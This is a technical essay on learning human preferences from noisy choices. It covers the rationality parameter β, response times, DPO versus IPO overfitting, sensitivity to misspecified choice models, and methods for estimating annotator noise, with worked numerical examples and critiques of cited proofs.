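Wu and colleagues' experiments are closer to preference learning because they concern people's choices. They used the drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds and then gives the corresponding answer. A network took a set of choices and response times and estimated the person's parameters, such as how fast they gathered evidence.

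When the network was trained only on clean simulations, a single stray response could noticeably distort its estimates. Wu and colleagues then trained new networks with 10% of the simulated responses replaced by random guesses with unusual response times. The best of these gave reasonable average estimates until about 25% of the responses in one of the two test conditions were stray, so a network trained on moderate noise can tolerate considerably more.

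The training noise that gave this protection also made the same network's estimates on clean data about 12% to 24% less accurate, depending on the parameter. Less noise reduced this loss of accuracy but also the protection. The kitchen network trained at β = 10 on true preferences lost no accuracy on clean answers, perhaps because its users' mistakes were concentrated on close comparisons, where answers reveal little anyway.

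Wu and colleagues also applied two networks to real data from three people who judged whether images were bright or dark. The network trained with stray responses gave similar estimates whether or not the researchers first removed suspiciously fast and slow responses. Removing those responses changed the other network's estimates a good deal for two of the people when they had been told to respond quickly.

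The type of training noise also mattered. Networks trained with stray response times spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds resisted very slow responses best, but very fast ones misled them sooner. For a preference predictor, this suggests that varying β may not be enough if real users also make mistakes unrelated to the utility gap, such as clicking the wrong button on an easy comparison. A developer could add a small rate of random answers to the simulation.

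Wu and colleagues suggest varying the rate of stray responses across simulated datasets so that the network can estimate the rate for each person, which is the same idea as training over a range of βs. They did not test this suggestion, and they expect the rate to be hard to estimate when stray responses are rare.

#### Choosing the range

Training over a range still requires choosing the range, and too much noise can do harm. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained language-model agents to complete tasks despite ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. In one comparison, agents trained with controlled noise scored highest on all four measures, and agents trained with uncontrolled noise scored below agents trained with none. On the first measure, the scores were 21.5 for controlled noise, 16 for no noise and 13.25 for uncontrolled noise. The tasks have little in common with preference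 prediction, but the pattern is the same as in the kitchen.

Real people's answers can help set the range of training noise even though nobody knows the true preferences behind them. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) presents a method that learns how real observations differ from simulated ones while it trains the network that estimates the posterior. The method needs real observations but no correct answers for them, and it beat earlier methods on several test problems with faulty simulators. A robot developer could likewise collect real people's picks and use them to make the simulated users' mistakes more realistic.

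## When do noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones?

Someone who always picks the better option reveals which option they prefer, but not by how much. Someone who sometimes picks the worse one can reveal both, because mistakes become rarer as the utility gap grows. But the learner has to know how the noise works and see enough choices to estimate how often the person makes mistakes.

### Order and strength

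Information about order alone is ordinal, and information about the size of the differences is cardinal. Suppose someone gives options A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 3. This is how often they pick the better option in each pair:

| Pair | Utility gap | Share at β = 1 | Log-odds at β = 1 | Share at infinite β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 100% |
| C over B | 2 | 88.1% | 2 | 100% |
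| C over A | 3 | 95.3% | 3 | 100% |

At β = 1, the log-odds equal the utility gaps. A learner who doesn't know β can still work out that the utility gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. At infinite β, the chooser always picks the option with higher utility. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C fit these choices, but so do 0, 2 and 3, or 0, 1 and 1,000.

The sizes of the differences in utility matter when a choice involves a trade-off. Suppose a robot can get its owner B for certain, or toss a coin between A and C. If A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, the coin toss is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than B. If B's utility is 2 instead, the coin toss is still worth 1.5, so B is better.

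Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a trade-off between two chatbots that answer the same three prompts. One avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and the other does slightly better on the remaining two. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best chatbot from labels that record only the better response in each pair. Their theorem assumes noise-free labels. If people made mistakes at known rates and judged each pair many times, developers could use the frequency of each choice to infer how much better one response was.

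### How much noisy behavior can reveal

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people acting in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had ten states with two possible actions in each, and every action led at random to one of two next states. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate rewards. The learner calculated the exact posterior over these candidates from up to 30 steps of behavior. It was given the decision problem and the exact model of how the person chose, including β. They scored the learner by its log loss on the true reward.

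After 30 steps, people with a β of 10 had revealed more than perfectly rational people. Very high or very low noise tended to reveal less. Chan and colleagues chose β = 10 as the best of several settings after seeing the results, which slightly favors the noisy people. But they found a similar pattern in a second environment, a small icy grid with holes and rewards. In these experiments β multiplies the total future reward of an action, so a β of 10 doesn't mean the same amount of noise as in the kitchen study.

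The grid shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose its two reward squares are worth either 1 each or 4 each. A rational person behaves the same way in both cases, but a noisy person makes fewer mistakes when the squares are worth 4, because each mistake then loses more reward. Their error rate is therefore some evidence of the size of the rewards.

Some systematic errors were also informative when the learner modeled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so the learner's log loss after watching them was 1.38, about the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when speed mattered more to them, and the learner's log loss fell to 0.69.

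Chan and colleagues also prove that noisy behavior can identify a reward when optimal behavior reveals nothing about it. Suppose one action earns a whole number of points from 1 to 10, and the other earns none. A person who chooses perfectly always takes the first action, so the learner finds out nothing about the number. With a β of 1, a noisy-rational person takes it 73.1% of the time if it earns 1 point, 88.1% if it earns 2 and 95.3% if it earns 3. Each number of points gives a different probability, so a learner who knows the exact probability can work out the number.

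In practice, a learner can only estimate that probability. Telling a 1-point gap from a 2-point gap with 95% reliability takes about 70 choices. Telling a 9-point gap from a 10-point gap takes about 140,000, because slips are extremely rare at both of those gaps.

A robot doesn't need to know the size of the reward if it only has to copy the person in the same situation. But suppose that in a new situation, trying earns the reward two times in seven and otherwise loses 1 point. Trying is then worthwhile if the reward is 3 points but not if it is 2. Chan and colleagues use a similar example to show that acting well in new conditions can require information that perfect behavior does not provide.

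All these results require the learner to have an accurate model of how the person errs. If a person chooses one option over another 88.1% of the time, the two differ by 2 points if β is 1, but by 1 point if β is 2. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that treats systematic errors as random can do worse than one that ignores the behavior.

### Unanimous choices give infinite scores

A score model can't exactly fit perfectly consistent choices with finite scores. If people pick A over B 9 times out of 10, the log-odds are ln 9, so a model that fits the pair exactly puts the two scores about 2.2 apart. At 99 times out of 100, the difference is 4.6. If people pick A every time, the log loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, from 0.007 at a difference of 5 to 0.00005 at a difference of 10.

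Any pair with only one recorded choice is unanimous, and most preference datasets consist of such pairs. Small samples often look unanimous too, like the five voters who all said "cat" in an earlier example.

Even real unanimity can hide large differences in importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would pick the corrected version in both cases, so the choice shares make the two improvements look equally large.

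Score models can still learn finite scores, because different pairs share parameters. Suppose a model scores responses only by their politeness, and the two responses in each of 100 pairs differ by one unit of politeness. If people pick the politer response in 73 pairs, the best-fitting score difference is about 1 per unit, even though nobody judged any pair twice, because similar pairs serve as repeats. But a model with enough parameters to get every recorded choice right can again keep lowering its loss by moving the scores further apart.

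Regularization, here a penalty on large scores, keeps the score difference from growing without limit. Suppose the penalty is λ/2 times the square of the difference. After a single pick of A, the best difference is 1.6 if λ is 0.1, 3.4 if it is 0.01 and 5.2 if it is 0.001. The scale then reflects the developer's choice of penalty more than how strongly the annotator felt. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

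### Overfitting in direct preference optimization

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) traced a weakness of DPO to these infinite differences. The best policy depends on the score difference divided by the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. An infinite difference is still infinite after this division, so the best policy never produces B, however heavy the penalty.

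In theory, RLHF with a separate reward model has the same optimum as DPO. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice don't fit unanimous choices perfectly, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the choice share itself in place of the log-odds. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the pull towards A stays finite. Suppose a policy starts out producing A and B equally often, and the penalty weight is 10:

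| Share of people who pick A | Final share of A under DPO | Final share of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| 90% | 55.5% | 51.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 51.2% |

When the last 10% of people come to prefer A, the final share jumps from 55.5% to 100% under DPO but hardly changes under IPO. However, with only one choice per pair, IPO does not recover how strongly the annotator preferred one option, because it targets the same change in log-odds on every pair.

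Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both methods on small problems with a few options, but not on language models. In one problem, the data contained three choices: A over B, B over C and A over C. The DPO policy ended up always producing A at every penalty weight they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to its starting point when the penalty was heavy.

#### Later replies

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), one of the earliest replies, points out that IPO limits changes in the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not in each probability separately. Both probabilities could fall from 20% to 1% without changing the ratio.

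Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, studied DPO when every response appears in only one pair and the policy can set each response's probability freely. The loss can then approach its minimum as long as the rejected responses become vanishingly unlikely relative to the preferred ones. So a policy can nearly minimize the loss while giving nearly all its probability to responses absent from the data. A heavier penalty can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change the limit. A real run may stop long before reaching that limit, as Kruzhilov's experiments with very small coefficients showed.

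Fisch and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model, then training the policy to match the differences between that model's scores. To allow for errors in the reward model, they also optimize for the worst case across several plausible reward models. Their method performed similarly to DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when the data were biased.

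Other methods keep DPO's single training stage. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes χPO, which uses a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and another method that adds ordinary training on the preferred responses to raise their probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, reports that the stronger penalty is provably robust to over-optimization, unlike standard DPO. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues trained several policies on separate parts of the data and combined them in a way that favors agreement.

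These methods limit the damage from extreme scores, but they add no new information about how strongly people felt.

### Response times and other signs of strength

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the time they take says something about the gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version of the drift diffusion model from the previous section in which evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the utility gap. The resulting choices follow the softmax rule exactly, and β is twice the height of the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the model gives these figures, with time in arbitrary units:

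| Utility gap | Picks of the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Between gaps of 3 and 5, the choice shares barely differ, but the average response time falls by 40%. For scores that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights. The error grows much more slowly when response times are used too. Their experiments support this, but they simulated all the response times, even in a test that used real images.

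Response times can also replace assumptions about the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that without such assumptions, choice shares don't reveal which option has the higher utility. Suppose X feels better than Y by 1 on 70% of occasions and worse by 5 on the other 30%. The person picks X 70% of the time, although Y is better by 0.8 on average.

In that example, the picks of Y would be unusually fast, because they happen when the felt difference is large. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test that counts how many times the person picks each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If X's count is never lower than Y's, Y cannot have the higher utility, whatever the shape of the noise. The proof assumes only some technical conditions and that larger felt differences lead to faster decisions. If the noise is symmetric, response times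 can also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared directly.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to networks that, like preference predictors, use a person's answers to adapt to that person. It shows theoretically that a network given only the person's choices cannot adapt correctly to every new set of preferences, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

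Real response times are messier, since some people are slow and some texts are long. *ResponseRank* presents a method that uses only the order of response times within a group, such as one annotator's answers. It trains a score model to give larger score differences to the pairs that the annotator decided faster. On simulated data, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

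On MultiPref, which used human annotators, response times did not help, possibly because they included time spent rating and justifying the picks. The annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points and let the model match the ordinary one with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement measures how often annotators make the same noisy choice, so the most useful signal in this test came from repeated labels.

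A developer can also ask people directly. Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state how much they would pay for the better response, in more than 25,000 comparisons. The labelers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This test favors the first model because it was trained on the same measure it was tested on.

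### Uncertainty about the world

People who choose without error can still reveal how strongly they prefer one outcome to another if they choose between uncertain outcomes. Suppose a person gives A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and can have either B for certain or a gamble that yields C with some probability and A otherwise. They will take the gamble only if the probability of C is above one third. The probability at which they switch reveals the ratio of the utility gaps.

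*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyzes decisions made under uncertainty, such as a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If tests were always conclusive, every competent doctor would make the same decisions, and nobody could tell from them how a doctor weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack. When tests are inconclusive, the doctor treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is above some threshold. A threshold of 20% means the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment.

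The number of decisions a learner needs depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. If patients' probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%, Laidlaw and Russell's formula guarantees that 74 decisions locate the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If every case is far from the threshold, no number of decisions will locate it that precisely.

In Chan and colleagues' noisy-rational model, the person's choices are random, whereas Laidlaw and Russell's doctor is unsure about the patient but chooses consistently. Laidlaw and Russell find random choice unrealistic here because it would mean that doctors sometimes, by chance, fail to treat obvious heart attacks. But their method requires the learner to know how likely a heart attack was given what the doctor saw, and it requires the doctor to minimize expected cost. They relax the second condition somewhat, for example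 to cover doctors who ignore some of the evidence.

### The price of measuring strength

When a learner only needs to know which of two options someone prefers, noise makes the task harder. Noise helps only with measuring strength, and this takes many choices. Suppose a researcher knows β and wants to measure a utility gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, from repeated choices between the same two options:

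| β | How often the person slips | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | about 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 27% | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 8% | about 230 |
| 5 | 0.7% | about 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 22,000 |

A β of about 2.4 is best. At higher values, slips are too rare to count reliably. At lower values, the shares are so close to 50% that small sampling errors obscure the gap. No single β is best for every pair, because the shares depend only on the product of β and the gap. For a gap ten times smaller, the best β is ten times higher.

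Overlapping comparisons greatly reduce the number of choices needed to measure a wide gap. Suppose β is 1 and two options differ by 10. Measuring this gap directly, with a standard error of 1, takes about 22,000 choices. If the researcher adds four options in between, spaced 2 apart, about 240 choices between neighbors are enough. The log-odds between neighbors add up to the total gap, provided that the softmax rule holds for each pair.

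The simulated users in the kitchen study gave only ten answers each, far too few to measure how often each user slipped. The robot also had to predict categories, such as whether the user wanted the cupboards closed, not how much the user cared. The users' slips therefore had little chance to reveal anything useful.

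## How costly is a wrong noise level, and can the right one be estimated?

A learner that uses Bayes' rule to infer utilities from choices needs a value for β, and many papers set it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much this harms learning by simulating people with known β.

The setting was a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colors. A reward function gave each color a number of points, and a robot had to infer those numbers from a person's feedback. The person could compare two routes, demonstrate a route, or choose when to stop the robot. There were only 1,000 candidate reward functions, so the robot could calculate the exact posterior.

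After five pieces of feedback, the robot averaged the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and planned the best route for that average. The researchers scored it by normalized regret, which is 0 if the robot earns as much as it could have by knowing the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

Ghosal and colleagues compared a robot that assumed a β of 1 with one that used a β fitted to separate calibration data and one that knew the true β. When people were much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the first robot did far worse than the other two, and the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. When people were more consistent than a β of 1 implies, all three robots had similar regret. They therefore advise developers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side.

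Assuming a low β did increase the error on a second measure, the squared difference between the inferred and true points. The researchers attribute this to reward functions that differ by a constant but lead to the same behavior. Averaging probably contributes too. The squares of the four numbers in each candidate added up to 1, but the squares in an average of different candidates always add up to less. Assuming a low β keeps the robot's estimate uncertain for longer, so the average shrinks more. But shrinking all the points by the same factor doesn't change the best route.

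### Real people and biased people

The researchers also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed the points for each color, so the researchers knew the true reward. To make the demonstrations hard, they had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. For each reward function, they fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four.

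The fitted β gave lower regret than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The difference for comparisons was not significant (p = 0.34). People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the default β of 1 was probably too low there, but it seems to have done little harm. The study's error bars treat its 35 trials as independent, although they come from only seven people. If the significance tests do the same, the p-values are too small.

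A fitted β can also help when people's errors don't follow the softmax rule. In one simulation, people cared too little about later rewards and too much about the most intense moments. The robot's regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help when people were too optimistic about their luck.

### Is a low β really the safer choice?

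The case for a low β depends on what a single answer can do to the true reward. Suppose the true gap between two options is g and the person picks the worse one. The true reward gives this pick a probability below exp(−βg), which falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. This table shows how much one answer lowers the log-likelihood of the true reward when the gap is 1:

| Assumed β | The person picks the better option | The person picks the worse option |
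|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 100 |

At a β of 100, one mistaken answer practically eliminates the true reward if any other candidate fits the answers. Log loss penalizes overconfident scores so heavily because of the same asymmetry.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is harmless if the person never makes a mistake. They incorrectly claim that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, meaning that no other reward makes the person's choices more likely. Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0.9, and the person correctly picks the first. With an assumed β of 1, the true utilities give this pick a probability of 0.525. Utilities of 1 and 0 give it a probability of 0.731, so they fit the choice better than the true utilities do.

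The proof mistakenly uses only the numerator of the softmax, exp(β × utility of the chosen option). The denominator, the sum over all the options, also depends on the reward, so a rival reward can make the choice more likely by giving the rejected option a lower utility. Fixing the size of the candidates, as in the grid, doesn't solve this. Utilities of about 0.74 and 0.67 have squares that add up to 1, as do utilities of 1 and 0, but the second pair fits the choice better.

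When a person correctly picks the better of two options, that pick has a probability of at least one half under the true reward, at any β, and at most 1 under any rival reward. A correct answer can therefore leave the true reward's log-likelihood at most ln 2, or about 0.69, below a rival's, while a wrong answer can leave it lower by any amount.

These small losses can add up, though. If the person picks the first option ten times in a row, the odds favoring utilities of 1 and 0 over the true 1 and 0.9 rise by a factor of 27. The limit on each loss also grows with the number of options, since a correct choice among k options can lower the true reward's log-odds against another reward by up to ln k.

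Another of their propositions is that the robot grows more confident as the assumed β rises. The same two candidates provide a counterexample. If both are equally likely beforehand and the person picks the first option once, the probability of the candidate with utilities of 1 and 0 becomes 58% at a β of 1, 62% at 3, 58% at 10 and 50% at 100. Once β is high enough, the pick is almost certain under both candidates, so it no longer helps to tell them apart.

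#### When a low β misleads

Assuming too low a β can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a person cares about a robot's tidiness and speed, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The learner is restricted to nonnegative weights whose squares add up to 1, as these do. It is trained on unlimited comparisons between runs that differ by one unit of tidiness but have the same speed. The person's true β is 1, so they pick the tidier run 65% of the time.

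| Assumed β | Inferred weight of tidiness | Inferred weight of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

At a β of 0.5, even the largest possible weight on tidiness can't fully explain how often the person picks the tidier run, so the learner gives speed no weight. At a β of 2, it gives speed too much weight but still ranks tidiness and speed in the right order. More varied comparisons would reduce both errors. If the overall size of the weights were also free to vary, as it is in most score models, a wrong β would only stretch or shrink them.

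Assuming too low a β can also lead a robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set the true β to 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for all three underrated the comparisons and overrated the demonstrations. In this case, the right values mattered most for choosing what to ask for. When the assumed β was too high for every type, the right values mattered more for interpreting the feedback.

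Even if β is the same for all kinds of feedback, the best kind to ask for depends on its value. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were consistent, because they could choose among many routes. Comparisons were better when people were noisy, because a very noisy person who can do anything will often do something uninformative, and a well-chosen comparison rules out those options.

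Jeon and colleagues studied a related case, in which a person could either correct a robot or switch it off. A separate β described how well the person chose between these two kinds of feedback. Using the wrong value for this β did little harm if the person's choice depended at least moderately on the reward. Treating the choice as informative was harmful when the person had made it at random.

They also found that the true β did not always give the lowest regret. This is probably because they calculated regret for a robot that draws a reward at random from its posterior. If one of two rewards has a probability of 73%, this robot acts on the wrong one 39% of the time, while a robot that always acts on the likelier one is wrong only 27% of the time. Assuming too high a β can make the robot draw the likelier reward more often, which partly corrects for this.

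#### An alternative to lowering β

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a different safeguard, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. It limits the damage from slips without treating every answer as unreliable. They assumed that people follow the softmax rule 90% of the time and answer at random the other 10%. Any answer to a two-way comparison then has a probability of at least 5%, so a slip can't lower the log-likelihood of the true reward by more than 3, however high β is. At a β of 10 and a gap of 1, the drop from a slip shrinks from 10 to 3, while the drop from a correct answer rises only to 0.05.

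### What if the choice rule itself is slightly wrong?

The softmax rule doesn't describe people's choices perfectly at any value of β. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked whether a small error in the assumed choice rule can cause a large error in the inferred reward (*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, 2022).

In the worst case, a small error in the model of human choice can lead the learner to infer the opposite of a person's true taste. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1. Those with one taste are more likely to pick low numbers, and those with the opposite taste are more likely to pick high ones. One person likes low numbers but is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this habit hardly changes their overall behavior, so the model is almost right. But if they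 pick exactly 1, the learner infers that they like high numbers.

Hong and colleagues prove that such a habit exists for any dataset with continuous actions, even if each observed action is the person's most likely one. Their theorem puts the squared reward error above half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. That bound is slightly too strong, because an estimate in the middle of the range can't be so far off. Only a quarter holds in general, but the error still doesn't shrink as the model of the person improves. The proof requires habits that match the observed actions exactly, which real people are unlikely to have. It also doesn't cover choices between two options, where no interval can be made arbitrarily narrow.

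#### A limit on the error

Under two assumptions, a better model of the person does guarantee a better reward estimate. First, the data must be good enough that a learner with the correct choice rule would recover the true reward. Second, the logarithm of each choice probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters. This means that its graph curves downward everywhere, by at least some amount c, so it has a single peak and no flat stretches. Then

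average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average Kullback–Leibler divergence

where the divergence is between the person's actual choice probabilities and those that the assumed rule gives for the true reward.

With unlimited data, the inferred reward has the lowest log loss that the assumed rule allows. The true reward's log loss exceeds this by at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, log loss rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from its lowest point, so the true reward can't be far from the inferred one. The published proof is longer, and one step treats choices made under the true reward as if the person had made them under the inferred one. The shorter argument avoids this problem and needs the second assumption only for the learner's own rule.

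The limit is tighter when c is larger. For a two-way choice with a β of 1 and gaps between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045, so a divergence of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.21 in the gap. With a β of 10 and the same range of gaps, c is about 10⁻¹¹, and the limit is too loose to be useful. This is because very different gaps produce nearly the same choices when people almost always pick the better option.

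The second assumption can fail in ordinary situations too. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is low or high, but not when it is in between, so the probability of going up has two peaks.

#### Experiments

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed choice rule relate to errors in the inferred reward, using three small grids and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Their simulated people misjudged how the world works, were shortsighted or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the choice rule came with small errors in the reward.

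They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. They then changed the learner's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The closer this model came to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

These tests were easy because each had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad. With many unknowns, an error in the choice rule can distort the result in more ways.

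*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares choice rules mathematically. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior is not robust to any departure from that assumption, while one that assumes noisy-rational behavior still infers a reward that leads to the right behavior under many kinds of departure. This result supports assuming some noise but doesn't establish how much to assume.

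### Why did a higher β work better in the robot study?

β has different roles in the grid and kitchen experiments, so the advice to assume a low β need not conflict with the kitchen study, where networks trained at β = 10 beat networks trained at the test users' own, lower β. In the grid, the robot already has the formula for calculating a posterior, and β is a number in that formula. Setting β too high makes the robot give too much weight to slips.

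A network has to learn that calculation from examples, and the heavy noise of users with a β of 1 may keep it from doing so. The kitchen study's baseline, which did no learning and assumed perfect users, failed on noisy answers, as expected from the grid results.

A simple experiment could check this explanation. The kitchen users had a limited set of possible preferences, so a program could calculate the exact posteriors over those preferences at several assumed βs. If the explanation is right, the users' true β should give the lowest average log loss, and the advantage of assuming β = 10 should disappear. Until someone tries this, the advice to err low applies to learners that calculate with β but is a poor guide to how much noise to put in a network's training data.

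### Estimating β with known rewards

The most direct way to estimate β is to tell people what to value and measure how often they choose the worse option. If one option is worth 1 point more than another and a person picks it 73 times out of 100, their β is ln(73/27), or about 1. With many comparisons, the estimate is the β that makes the recorded choices most likely. Ghosal and colleagues did this with four calibration rewards and five pieces of feedback on each.

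They report average errors of only 0.05 to 0.06 in the fitted β, which is surprisingly accurate for comparisons. Even with ideal gaps between the options' values, 20 two-way choices leave a standard error of about a third of β, so an average error of 0.06 suggests that many of the simulated people had a β well below 1.

A larger problem is that the estimate may not carry over to people's own preferences. Someone following a points table may be more careful than someone judging which of two poems they like, or may misread the table. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't always give people an artificial goal, and they leave methods that don't need one to future work.

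### Estimating β without known rewards

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that β can't be identified without a calibration reward. As the first section explained, choices depend only on the product of β and the utilities. But we can still compare one person's β with another's. Suppose two annotators share the same tastes and judge the same kind of pair many times. One picks A 88.1% of the time and the other 73.1%. Their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first has twice the β of the second, whatever the difference in utility between A and B.

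*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies this idea to a reward model. Its β is a weighted sum of an annotator's characteristics, such as age and familiarity with chatbots. The method fixes one weight at 1 to set the scale, then alternates between improving the reward model and improving the other weights. Each step is straightforward while the other part stays fixed, but solving for both at once is not, so the paper's guarantee requires a starting point reasonably close to the answer.

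PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, provided 42,306 comparisons. Compared with the baseline group, β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people who weren't sure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English made a difference of only 0.01.

These figures may not measure carefulness. The model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so a group with unusual tastes looks noisy. If older annotators happen to agree more with the average annotator, they will get a higher β even if they are no more careful. The confidence intervals, often only about 0.01 wide, also treat all the comparisons as independent, although each person contributed about 28 on average. The tests on real data don't compare the varying β with a constant one, so they don't show that varying β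 improves the reward model.

#### One β for each person

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each human teacher a separate β but assumes that all the βs are known in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), by Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, adds a way to estimate them from preference data. Its learner also chooses when to ask a question and whom to ask.

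In one simulation, a program that recommended academic conferences could consult three professors with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answered at random. The second was hardly better and would pick the better of two kinds of paper only 52% of the time, even when their relevance scores were 8 and 1. The program did better when it could choose which professor to ask, and when it could decide when to ask instead of asking only during a fixed opening period.

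Freedman and colleagues also mention that in three well-known RLHF projects, people disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. If everyone had the same tastes and every pair were equally hard, β times the gap would be about 1.1 to 1.9. Some of the disagreement surely reflects different tastes, so people are probably more consistent than these figures suggest.

Two methods from 2026 estimate reliability without known rewards. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the true preference in each pair and estimating how often each annotator reports it correctly. According to the paper, this accounts for difficulty, so annotators with many ambiguous pairs don't get unfairly low scores. The adjustment is probably only partial, because the method uses the same error rates for an annotator's clear and ambiguous pairs. An annotator who happens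 to get more ambiguous pairs can therefore still look less reliable than an equally consistent colleague.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that act as judges. It adds a parameter for each judge, much like a separate β, to the Bradley–Terry formula. One version has a separate parameter for each aspect of quality, because a judge may be reliable about grammar but not about facts.

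*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, objects that a single β per annotator stays the same in every context, although noise can vary by topic. Horter and colleagues even change β from one answer to the next, lowering it when they suspect bias, as a later section explains.

### β changes with time

β varies even for one person doing one task. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave 30 people puzzles with eight possible answers, only one correct. After practicing with 10 seconds per puzzle, each person did 285 test puzzles, each with a limit of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing how long they would have.

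The researchers assumed that time affected only β and that the utilities of the answers stayed the same. The fitted β rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount to β. β clearly rose with time, but three time limits are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The researchers had to set one value of β by hand, so their results show how β changes but not how noisy people are in absolute terms.

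An estimate of β from annotators with no time limit will therefore be too high for the same annotators under a deadline. Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it for a learner that uses β in its calculations.

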